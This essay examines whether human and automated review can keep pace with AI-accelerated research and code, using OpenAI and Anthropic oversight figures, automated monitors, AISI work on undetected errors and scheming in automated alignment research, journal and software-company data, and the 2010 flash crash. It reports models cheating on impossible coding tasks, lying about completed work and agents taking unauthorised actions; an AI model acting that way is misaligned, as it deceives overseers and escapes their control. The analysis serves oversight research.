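OpenAI's ratio of agents to people is much lower than the one in Lermen's scenario. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, with a workday counted as eight hours. That is 124 agent-hours a week for each full-time researcher, compared with Lermen's 1,680 for each reviewer. If OpenAI's researchers had done nothing but review, each would have had about three hours for every ten-hour result, and they have less than that because they have other work. The ratio is rising quickly, since before June the agents' total running time was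 still below the people's total working time.

The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and each researcher in the top tenth was using more than $7,000. If cost is any guide to volume, a researcher in the top tenth has at least ten times as much agent work to review as the median researcher.

The company announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI counted only tasks where it could find out what had happened.

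Each intervention slows an agent down, but it also gives a person a look at the work before it is finished. As agents need less help, some of these checks will disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. Colleagues may already be seeing less of each other's work too. OpenAI reports that researchers are asking fewer questions in a main channel for technical support from other teams, and that one team has stopped holding office hours for people with troublesome experiments. The company treats this as a bottleneck removed, which it probably is, but an experienced colleague helping with a broken experiment might also have noticed that it was badly designed.

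Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies disclose how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions and how they use their computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models were "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area where Claude worked fully autonomously. It based the measurement on internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

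About 30,000 agents ran at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, three times as many as in Lermen's estimate. They made more than a billion decisions in August. A thousand full-time reviewers would have had about two-thirds of a second for each, so having people review decisions is hardly more practical than having them read tokens. The company instead uses an automated monitor that examines every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. It blocked one action in 47,000, or about 21,000 over the month.

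A slower system checks the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts in every thousand are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. A person therefore sees one transcript in every one or two million through this system. That is already close to the fraction of the text that Lermen expected people to be able to read in 2030.

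The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because its staff also see agents' work when they use the results or approve code. The number 50 reflects what the software flagged as urgent rather than a shortage of human time, since a large company could surely look at more. People could estimate how much the software misses by fully checking a random sample of the transcripts it did not pass on. Harm can also happen before anyone reviews the work. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered only days afterwards that its agents had taken unauthorised actions.

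People at Anthropic have felt the pressure most directly in code. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the company's new bottleneck. Contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, pointed out that producing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research. Kwa still calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Kwa also disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

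The newest evidence comes from METR, an outside reviewer with access to Anthropic's internal data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi relays METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. Readers can do little to check these conclusions. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

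On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which shows how long a careful review can take. METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date, and Anthropic's agents had been working throughout.

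Neither company has published how many mistakes get past its reviewers, a figure that would settle most of this question. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that existing data, mostly from capability benchmarks, may not show whether oversight can keep pace, and they propose metrics that would.

### How honest research could still mislead

Counting results treats every mistake as equally easy to find. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, expect automated researchers' mistakes to be harder to find than people's. They deliberately leave sabotage aside, so in their scenario no agent is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal of its own. The agents do alignment research on their successor and produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate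 of how likely the successor is to be scheming. If the estimate is reassuring, the company deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the AI after it.

Some of the tasks along the way are crisp, such as proving a theorem, while others are fuzzy, such as deciding whether a laboratory test of honesty is evidence of honesty elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Science has recovered from many such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an invisible medium carried light, and they gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. An AI company may not get the chance to correct a mistaken assessment, because it could rely on the assessment to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

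They give five reasons why automated research would make this worse. A perfect imitator of a researcher would escape some of them.

Developers reward agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that survive training tend to be those people don't notice. Current agents also misrepresent what they have done on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed a task in 29% of samples. An imitator learns to match a person and isn't rewarded for approval, so it would make the same mistakes as that person, in the same proportions. But the institution would bring the problem back if it acted only on the proposals that most impressed its reviewers.

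Agents also make mistakes unlike human ones. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name and learn that it is being tested. Few human researchers would do this, so few reviewers would look for it. A nearly perfect imitator might do it more often than the researcher it imitates, though a perfect one would not. If the imitator's probabilities differ from the researcher's by up to 0.1 percentage points, as many as ten of 10,000 proposals a week could contain something the researcher would never have written, whereas one such proposal in two years of a single researcher's output would be only a curiosity.

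Shared mistakes are a bigger problem with imitators than with human researchers. Bowkis and colleagues worry that agents with the same training will share assumptions, and that whoever combines their findings will treat them as independent. Suppose an assessor initially thinks a new model has a 50% chance of scheming. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each twice as likely if the model is safe than if it is scheming. If the results are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming drops to about 0.1%. If they all depend on one assumption, and are all right or all wrong together, they provide only as much evidence as one paper. The odds are then 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is still 33%. An assessor who wrongly treats the results as independent will therefore greatly underestimate the chance of scheming, even if no single paper contains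 an error.

Copies of one researcher share that person's blind spots, so ten papers by those copies may count for little more than one. Developers could copy many people instead, which would help if those people really disagree.

The amount of evidence is also a problem, and imitating researchers faithfully does not reduce it. More papers mean more errors, more pressure to review quickly and more hidden connections between findings. An agent could select a few key papers for people to read, but everyone would then depend on its judgement of which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more elaborate remedy, in which an agent condenses a large body of research into a handful of new studies. Developers would score these studies by how well a separate agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original research. This might give people a manageable amount to check, but nobody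 has yet shown that it works, and it would preserve any mistake shared across the original research.

The last worry is about arguments that no human can follow. A single paper by a copied researcher would not contain any, because the original researcher could have written it, but a long series of papers might. If copies complete several centuries of work in a year, with each paper relying on earlier ones, a human specialist could follow any single step but never have time to learn enough to judge the latest paper.

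### Why some of the checking may keep up

In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more hopeful, mainly because some research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. Carlsmith sorts research into three groups. In "number-go-up" work, people check whether a clear measurement improves. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits the data. These questions are less exact, but biologists and physicists have a good record of agreeing on the answers. Conceptual research has no experiments or proofs to rely on, so people can only evaluate it by thinking about it, as in philosophy.

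Carlsmith classes much alignment research as normal science. People could therefore automate that part first and use it to improve the evaluation of everything else. Automated researchers could run very large numbers of experiments on whether AI helps people find mistakes, for example by breaking a judgement into smaller ones or having two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. They could also study whether an AI that behaves well on problems people can check still does so on harder ones.

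This addresses the fixed 40 hours of review in the earlier arithmetic by letting review capacity grow. In a modest example from Anthropic, a retrospective analysis found that an automated check would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, according to The Next Web. That is a useful gain, since the checks in place at the time had missed those bugs, but it is small beside an eightfold increase in merged code.

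Anthropic's April experiment tests the hopeful case more directly. The company gave nine Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and let them propose hypotheses, run experiments and share findings in a common forum. The score was the share of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model at its best that the training recovered. The agents recovered 97% of the gap for about $18,000, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week.

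The comparison somewhat favors the agents, since 800 hours is about ten times what two people work in a week. The result is still impressive, and a reviewer could begin checking it by measuring one number again, because people had chosen the problem and the score in advance. Bowkis and colleagues accept that agents can do this kind of work, but they worry about what comes next, when someone has to decide whether a high score means that the method would control a far more capable system, or when agents begin to design the scores themselves. A flaw in a score affects every later study that tries to improve that score.

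Carlsmith concedes much of this. Alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, and a failed safety assessment may not allow a second attempt in the way a failed training run does. AI assistance also has limits. A large team of untrained people probably could not judge a new result in string theory, even if it were broken into many small questions. Carlsmith replies that the first automated researchers need only match the best human experts, and that evaluating work at that level is substantially easier than evaluating a superintelligence's work.

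The essay also considers training an AI to copy a particular researcher, Bob. We judge a colleague's work partly by reading it and partly by what we know about the colleague, but we usually lack that background knowledge about an AI. If an AI trained on enough of Bob's work could be trusted to act like him even where nobody can check its output, we could rely on what we know about Bob, and copying him would be a fast route to automated research. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether such training would work, but thinks experiments could investigate it. The experiments would compare the copy with Bob on one piece of work at a time, so they would not show what happens once the copy produces work faster than his colleagues can review it.

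Carlsmith also suggests that automated researchers could keep working while people evaluate the results as they appear and step in only when they find a problem. That seems workable with Anthropic's nine agents. But if reviewers needed a month to find a flaw in one early result, ten thousand copies of Bob would by then have done more than 800 years of full-time human work, some of it based on the flawed result.

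## Journals and a software firm after AI sped up drafting

AI companies have published little about how many mistakes their reviewers miss or how those reviewers worked before agents arrived. A management journal and a mid-sized software company kept better records, which researchers have used to compare review before and after AI sped up the writing. In both cases, the writers used AI as an assistant or an agent, not as a faithful copy of a person. The volume of work to review rose 42% at the journal and about threefold at the company, far less than the thousandfold increase in the earlier example, but both still had to change how they reviewed.

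### More submissions to Organization Science

*Organization Science* is a prominent management research journal. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied 6,957 first submissions to it from January 2021 to February 2026, along with 10,389 reviews. They left out the 21% of reviews that arrived as PDF files. All four researchers are editors of the journal, so they could examine rejected papers as well as published ones.

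Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. The paper labels the earlier period as before ChatGPT, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about halfway through it. If authors were already submitting more in 2023, the full increase is larger than 42%. During the pandemic, submissions had risen by 20%.

To find out how much of the growth involved AI, the editors used Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, from 0% to 100%. They scored the abstracts, then the full text of about 230 papers to check whether the abstract was a fair guide. On average it was, though some papers had a human-sounding abstract and a heavily AI-written body, and others the reverse. Submissions from before ChatGPT provided a test of the program, since hardly anyone could have used a modern chatbot to write them. Pangram classed nearly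 all of them as human.

An independent evaluation that the editors cite found that Pangram labeled human text as AI less than once in 1,000 times and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of AI text. The evaluation covered models from 2025 and earlier, so the error rates for newer ones are less certain. Pangram also can't detect whether authors used AI for background research or to write their analysis code. The editors report only totals and don't judge individual papers by their scores.

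After ChatGPT's release, the number of submissions with scores below 15% fell, but the number with higher scores rose by more. By February 2026, most submissions contained some AI writing.

The abstracts also became harder to read. The editors used the Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as sentences get longer and words have more syllables. The average score fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026, which is a large drop. But a low score does not prove that a paper is badly written or that its research is poor, and nearly everyone who reviewed the editors' report asked whether such formulas measure writing quality. AI text also used the passive voice less, contained less hedging and was more specific.

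*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) assumes the opposite, that everyone can now produce competent academic prose. Polished writing used to suggest that an author had put in months of effort. It no longer does, so Kostakos wants reviewers to mostly ignore the writing. At *Organization Science*, however, heavy use of AI was still a sign that editors would reject a paper. The table covers submissions after ChatGPT's release. A desk rejection is one that an editor makes without sending the paper to reviewers.

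| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk rejections | Invitations to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The 3.2% in the bottom row may still rise, because 46 of those 473 papers had received neither a rejection nor an invitation. The figures don't show that AI made the papers worse, because the AI score no longer had a statistically significant effect on the decision when the editors compared papers by the same author. Authors with weaker papers may use more AI, but the journal receives more weak papers either way.

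Desk rejection protected reviewers from much of the increase because editors could recognise many of the extra papers as weak before anyone studied them in detail. But a faithful imitator's ten-thousandth paper would be as good as the researcher's usual work, so editors would desk-reject the same share of its papers as they had of the researcher's, and the rest would all need reviewers.

Even this fairly easy triage took a lot of work. The journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60, almost entirely to handle 42% more papers. The average load stayed about the same for deputy editors and reviewers, and fell in some cases for senior editors. Some deputy editors still handled more than 250 papers a year. All of them are volunteers, and Gartenberg and colleagues report that they are getting tired.

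### Charging for submissions

Much of the extra volume seems to have come from universities that reward publication counts. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their papers in a set of leading journals. The editors identified schools whose output in those journals then grew more than the median, and matched them with schools that had similar records before 2005. After ChatGPT's release, the faster-growing schools increased their submissions to *Organization Science* more than the matched schools did, and the difference came entirely from papers with AI scores above 15%. The editors call their measure of incentives noisy, but the result suggests that easier drafting increased submissions most where authors already had a reason to write more.

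They therefore suggest a submission fee that is low for an author with one paper under review and rises with the number under review at once. They worry that this could be hard on authors with little money and penalise people who produce a lot of good research. They also suggest using AI-detection scores to mark papers for closer scrutiny, but they oppose automatic rejection because authors would learn to get around it. These are ideas for discussion, with no evidence yet of how well they would work.

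If a journal ever received papers from imitators, it would have to treat all copies of a researcher as one author. Otherwise ten thousand copies could each submit a single paper at the lowest rate.

A journal that restricts submissions may also send them elsewhere. The editors searched for papers they had rejected and found that 1.9% of those with AI scores above 70% had since appeared in some journal, compared with 0.8% of those scoring below 15%. None of the high-scoring papers had reached a selective journal. The 1.9% is only about eight papers, and many others were probably still under review. But it shows that a paper rejected by one journal's reviewers can still get past another's. Other venues are under pressure too. Gartenberg and colleagues report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received 75% more submissions in 2025 than in 2023, and that some AI-generated research made it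 into the programme.

### A company that asked for twice the code

In June 2025 the software company's chief technology officer set its several hundred engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code. Merging it adds the change to the shared code, usually after a colleague has reviewed it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

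The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. But AI may not account for the whole increase. Developers began using the tools at different times, so He and colleagues could compare each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is that the tools multiplied output by 1.46.

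The researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound on what companies in general should expect. The company was young and keen on AI, it set no limit on spending for the tools, and everyone knew about the target. It also had a lot of new code, and adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The upper bound applies only to the gain in speed. A company whose output grew more slowly could still have a worse mismatch between output and review if it had fewer willing reviewers.

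| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests across the company | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers who review | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merge rate | 91% | 85% |

Pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, but the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. Approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This is close to a direct measurement of people's capacity for careful review, and it suggests that they had little to spare when output grew.

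The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, and the share without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number without review increased about ninefold. The number without a written human comment increased about fourfold. As in the earlier arithmetic, unreviewed work grew much faster than total work.

Reviewers probably read each change less closely than before, since they doubled their approvals without comment even though the AI-written changes were usually larger than the others. Approval without comment is not always rubber-stamping, because a reviewer can read a small, clear change carefully and have nothing to add.

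The company also tried two of the four responses in the earlier example, one after the other. At first the queue grew, and in 2025 the slowest tenth of pull requests came to take more than 66 hours from the first piece of code to the final decision. That figure fell in early 2026, but only because more changes were bypassing human reviewers. Late in the period, the company began to use AI review with automatic approval. Among changes that still received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took more than 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

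Open-source software shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI-related code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of it. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very productive people account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Projects also approved these pull requests faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. One would expect the reverse, because newcomers are less likely to know what a change might break.

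### What a steady revert rate can show

He and colleagues checked whether more mistakes were getting through now that people read so much less of the code. They looked at reverts, which are changes that undo earlier changes. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests by the end of the period, and their share of a developer's work did not rise after that developer started using AI.

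He and colleagues also checked whether people who submitted AI-written changes came back within a week or two to fix something in the same code repository. These people did so somewhat more often than after other changes, but they were also more likely, by about as much, to come back with a new feature, so they were probably just busier there.

These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If AI reviewers had approved many changes that broke the product within days, engineers would have had to undo them.

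The revert rate is much less informative about mistakes that take longer to find. Someone has to notice a mistake before anyone can undo it, and fewer people were reading the code. A security hole might go unnoticed for years. Code that works but nobody understands may never be reverted, even if it makes every later change harder. Engineers may also repair a faulty change instead of undoing it. At the usage levels of April 2026, AI use was associated with 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old mistakes or new ones.

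The number of reverts can grow even when the share of changes reverted stays steady. By the same estimate, reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, and the company had more developers at work. Whether the extra output is worth the additional reverts depends on how much harm one bad change can do.

The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because it measures how much the reviewers approved, and by 2026 the company had changed who was reviewing.

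A steady revert rate could mean that AI reviewers catch about as much as the colleagues they replaced, or that those colleagues caught few of the mistakes that lead to reverts, so the company lost little when they stopped reading. In the earlier formula, when *c* (the share of bad items that a proper review catches) is close to zero, escaped errors grow only in proportion to output, so the error rate hardly changes. We can't tell from He and colleagues' data which explanation is right. Planting known faults in some changes and recording who finds them would be a better test.

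### Whether machines can do the reviewing

If AI can write faster than people can review, it can presumably review faster too. Outside mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof line by line, an AI reviewer gives an opinion, whose value depends on its quality.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with high-quality human ones. They used 124 papers that academics had submitted between 2019 and 2026 to rapidPeer, a service that gives authors comments on a draft before they send it to a journal. Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, where both work, developed the service. Experts choose the reviewers, who are well paid and may get more work if they do well. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

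Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper twice. The first time it had only the manuscript and the human reviewers' instructions. The second time it had instructions written for an AI and searched the web about twelve times per review. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared the AI reviews with the human ones. It first identified the relevant topics from the paper alone, so that a review would not lose marks for failing to discuss figures when the paper had none. Former editors of major journals also judged a sample of pairs without knowing which review was which.

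The AI reviews scored much better than the human reviews on every measure. They contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. An AI judge might prefer AI writing, so King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test the effect, and checked the claims in each review against the manuscript.

This is strong evidence that an AI can give authors useful comments. Its implications for deciding which papers to publish are less clear. The service asks reviewers to help an author revise rather than concentrate on whether the paper meets a particular standard. A reviewer could write the better of two sets of suggestions and still miss a flaw that should have prevented publication. King and Worthington also did not measure how much the authors' revisions improved the papers, or what would happen if every journal switched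 to AI reviewers.

Other comparisons are more mixed. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal in which two editors preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. In a Carnegie Mellon University study, scientists judged every separate point in a set of reviews, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of the papers. These studies used different models and papers, and the newest models may well be better than some of those tested.

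AI reviewers also raise more points than people do. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) pools the concerns that human reviewers raised about each paper and counts how many of them another review repeats. For papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, a GPT model repeated 52% of the concerns, while a human reviewer repeated 27% of the other reviewers' concerns. But the model raised a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with 11 for people, and the two rates were comparable after adjusting for length.

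In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), AI reviewers of 20 computer architecture papers added an average of 29 comments per paper to those people had made. Many of these may be valid, but somebody has to find out which. CMU compared its own reviewing system with two public ones on 78 papers. The one that raised the most points averaged 18.6 per paper, with a precision of 57.6%. If precision here means the share of points that are sound, an author would have to find and discard about eight unsound ones in each review. CMU's system averaged 4.7 points per paper, with a precision of 95.5%. So authors can avoid the extra work, at least if they can accept a reviewer that mentions fewer problems.

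People may use AI for reviewing differently in practice than in these tests. Over 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science* involved some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript and adjusted for each reviewer's habits. Judging by their wording, reviews with more AI writing tended to focus more on theory and less on data. Heavily AI-written reviews also covered a narrower range of topics as a group. These reviews had no detectable effect on whether editors accepted a paper, and the editors think they were probably ignoring them. A hurried reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot may get a worse review than King and Worthington did with careful instructions and the model's maximum reasoning effort.

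An AI reviewer's scores can depend heavily on its instructions. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), five AI reviewers scored the same 120 papers. All five gave higher average scores than the human reviewers under standard instructions, by 0.4 to 2.9 points, but three gave lower scores than the humans under strict instructions. As its title suggests, the paper is mainly about whether authors can get higher scores from AI reviewers by how they phrase their work.

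King and Worthington list manipulation among the known weaknesses of AI reviewers, along with excessive leniency, failure to reward novelty and a bias towards famous authors and institutions. An author with access to the same model can also try one version of a paper after another until it scores well, which no human reviewer would tolerate. An institution that acted only on the proposals an AI reviewer rated highest would have the same problem, even if honest copies had written them.

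However, human peer review is a fairly low standard for a replacement to meet. King and Worthington cite research showing that reviewers often disagree, miss major errors and resist unorthodox findings, and that there is little overall evidence that review improves papers. A replacement could therefore be imperfect and still be an improvement, and where there is already more output than people can review, it only has to be better than no review.

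In the earlier example, nearly all of the 200 bad proposals a week escaped when the institution released what its people had no time to review. An AI reviewer that caught 80% of them would reduce that to 40, and one that caught half would reduce it to 100. Either would be a great improvement on releasing the proposals unread, but 40 is still a thousand times the 0.04 a week that escaped when the institution acted only on what its people had checked.

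False alarms would be another problem. If the AI reviewer also objected to 10% of the 9,800 good proposals, it would stop 980 of them a week. The institution could discard those and still have 8,820, but its staff could not look into each objection, because they have time for only ten.

A second AI reviewer would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of bad proposals. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 16%. But two runs of the same model may well miss the same proposals, and then the second catches almost nothing new. Disagreement among human reviewers, which makes peer review look unreliable, has some value here because one reviewer may notice what another overlooked. In its 2026 round, AAAI, another large AI conference, kept its human reviewers and added a clearly labelled AI review for each of the 22,977 papers it sent for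 full review.

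## The flash crash of May 2010 and automatic trading halts

Financial exchanges receive too many orders for anyone to review each one. Brokers can limit an order before they send it, and exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when a measured quantity, usually a price, crosses a threshold. US exchanges extended these rules to individual shares after 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour.

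The main account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and shares. Unless another source is named, the figures below come from an edited version of the report's summary, reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

### One sale at two speeds

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a contract worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A seller of E-Minis gains when the index falls, so the sale protected the company against losses on shares it owned.

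The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale was taking. The sale finished in about 20 minutes.

The same company had made a sale at least as large within the preceding twelve months. That time, its traders entered some orders by hand over the course of a day and used several programs that took into account price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, an average of at most 250 a minute. On 6 May the company sold about 3,750 a minute, at least 15 times as many.

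The two sales were similar decisions carried out at different speeds, and the faster one gave the rest of the market less time to respond. Much of the buying at any moment comes from intermediaries, who buy from sellers and soon resell. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that the intermediaries in this market together never held more than 6,000 contracts on 6 May or the three days before. If nobody else had bought, the slower sale would have filled that capacity in 24 minutes and the faster one in about two. Investors who might hold the contracts for longer need time to notice a lower price and decide to buy.

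The comparison isn't perfect, because the market was already weak on 6 May. Traders were worried about European debt, and the value of waiting orders to buy E-Minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. The company had changed its method as well as its speed. A faithful imitator of the traders who handled the earlier sale would have watched the price and might have slowed down as it fell, but it could not have made other investors decide any faster.

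### How trading volume fed on itself

The program's rule linked its speed to other people's trading, which its own sales helped to increase.

1. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, were among the first buyers. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts.
2. These traders seldom hold more than three or four thousand contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000, and their total trading reached nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the market's volume. The price fell by about 3%.
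3. The higher volume made the program sell faster, although longer-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders.
4. With too few other buyers, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell by another 1.7%.

A simplified calculation shows how much resale can matter. Suppose other people trade 20,000 contracts a minute independently of the program, and each contract the program sells changes hands *r* times in a minute, counting the first sale. Total volume settles at 20,000/(1 − 0.09*r*). If nobody resells, *r* is 1 and the program sells about 1,980 contracts a minute. If *r* is 5, it sells about 3,270, and if *r* is 8, about 6,430. Once *r* exceeds 11.1, volume never settles, and the program sells more every minute until it runs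 out of contracts. Real traders don't resell at a constant rate, but the calculation shows why a 9% cap was less cautious than it looks.

By 2:45:28 the waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. At that rate it could have used up the remaining orders by itself in under half a minute.

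The regulators' staff concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity, meaning the market's ability to absorb orders without a large change in price. Liquidity in the E-Mini can still vanish when sellers need it most. CME Group, which runs the futures market, found that the depth of waiting orders in one mid-morning period fell by about 27% in the week before the US tariff announcement of April 2025, and had fallen a further 68% by 7 April.

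### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds under a rule meant to prevent a cascade of stop orders. A stop order is an instruction to sell automatically if the price falls to a chosen level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the rule halted trading if such a cascade would have moved the price by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6% at the time. During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price.

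Some of the selling pressure eased during the pause, and more buyers came forward. The price stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. By 3:08 it had almost returned to its level before the drop. The company's program kept running until about 2:51 and sold the remaining 40,000 contracts in a little over five minutes, more than twice as fast as before the halt.

The timing is good evidence that the halt helped. CME Group (2010) says the halt gave traders time to supply the missing orders, though the company was also defending its own market. The price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, which might have attracted buyers even without a halt, but we can't tell from one event how long that would have taken.

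Individual shares fared worse. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that people could check for faulty data or excessive risk. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but when many paused at once, few buyers remained. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but only in a selection of shares, because their staff could not keep up with a nearly tenfold increase in volume.

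Some sell orders could then be filled only against stub quotes, placeholder offers at absurd prices that firms post to satisfy a duty to quote. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, some at a penny and others at $100,000. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel all of these trades. More than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes traded within 10% of their 2:40 prices.

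A halt on one exchange did not protect shares that also traded elsewhere. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several companies, but CME Group found that their prices kept falling as orders moved to other exchanges. Shares in the consulting company Accenture briefly traded at one cent.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group objected to the emphasis on one seller. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. It sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. The regulators had not named the company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. The firm maintained in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that the market could normally absorb trades of that size easily.

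The company's share of trading volume understates its role, because much of that volume was traders passing the same contracts around. Net sales are a better measure. Between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term sellers sold about 80,000 more contracts than they bought, and longer-term buyers took only about 50,000 of them. The company sold 35,000 contracts, which is more than the gap of about 30,000. Prices might still have fallen without its sales, since some of those buyers probably bought only because the price had dropped.

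CME Group's point about the recovery is harder to answer. If the company could sell faster while the price rose, fast selling alone was not enough to cause a crash. The damage came from selling quickly when there were few buyers. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, also concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit.

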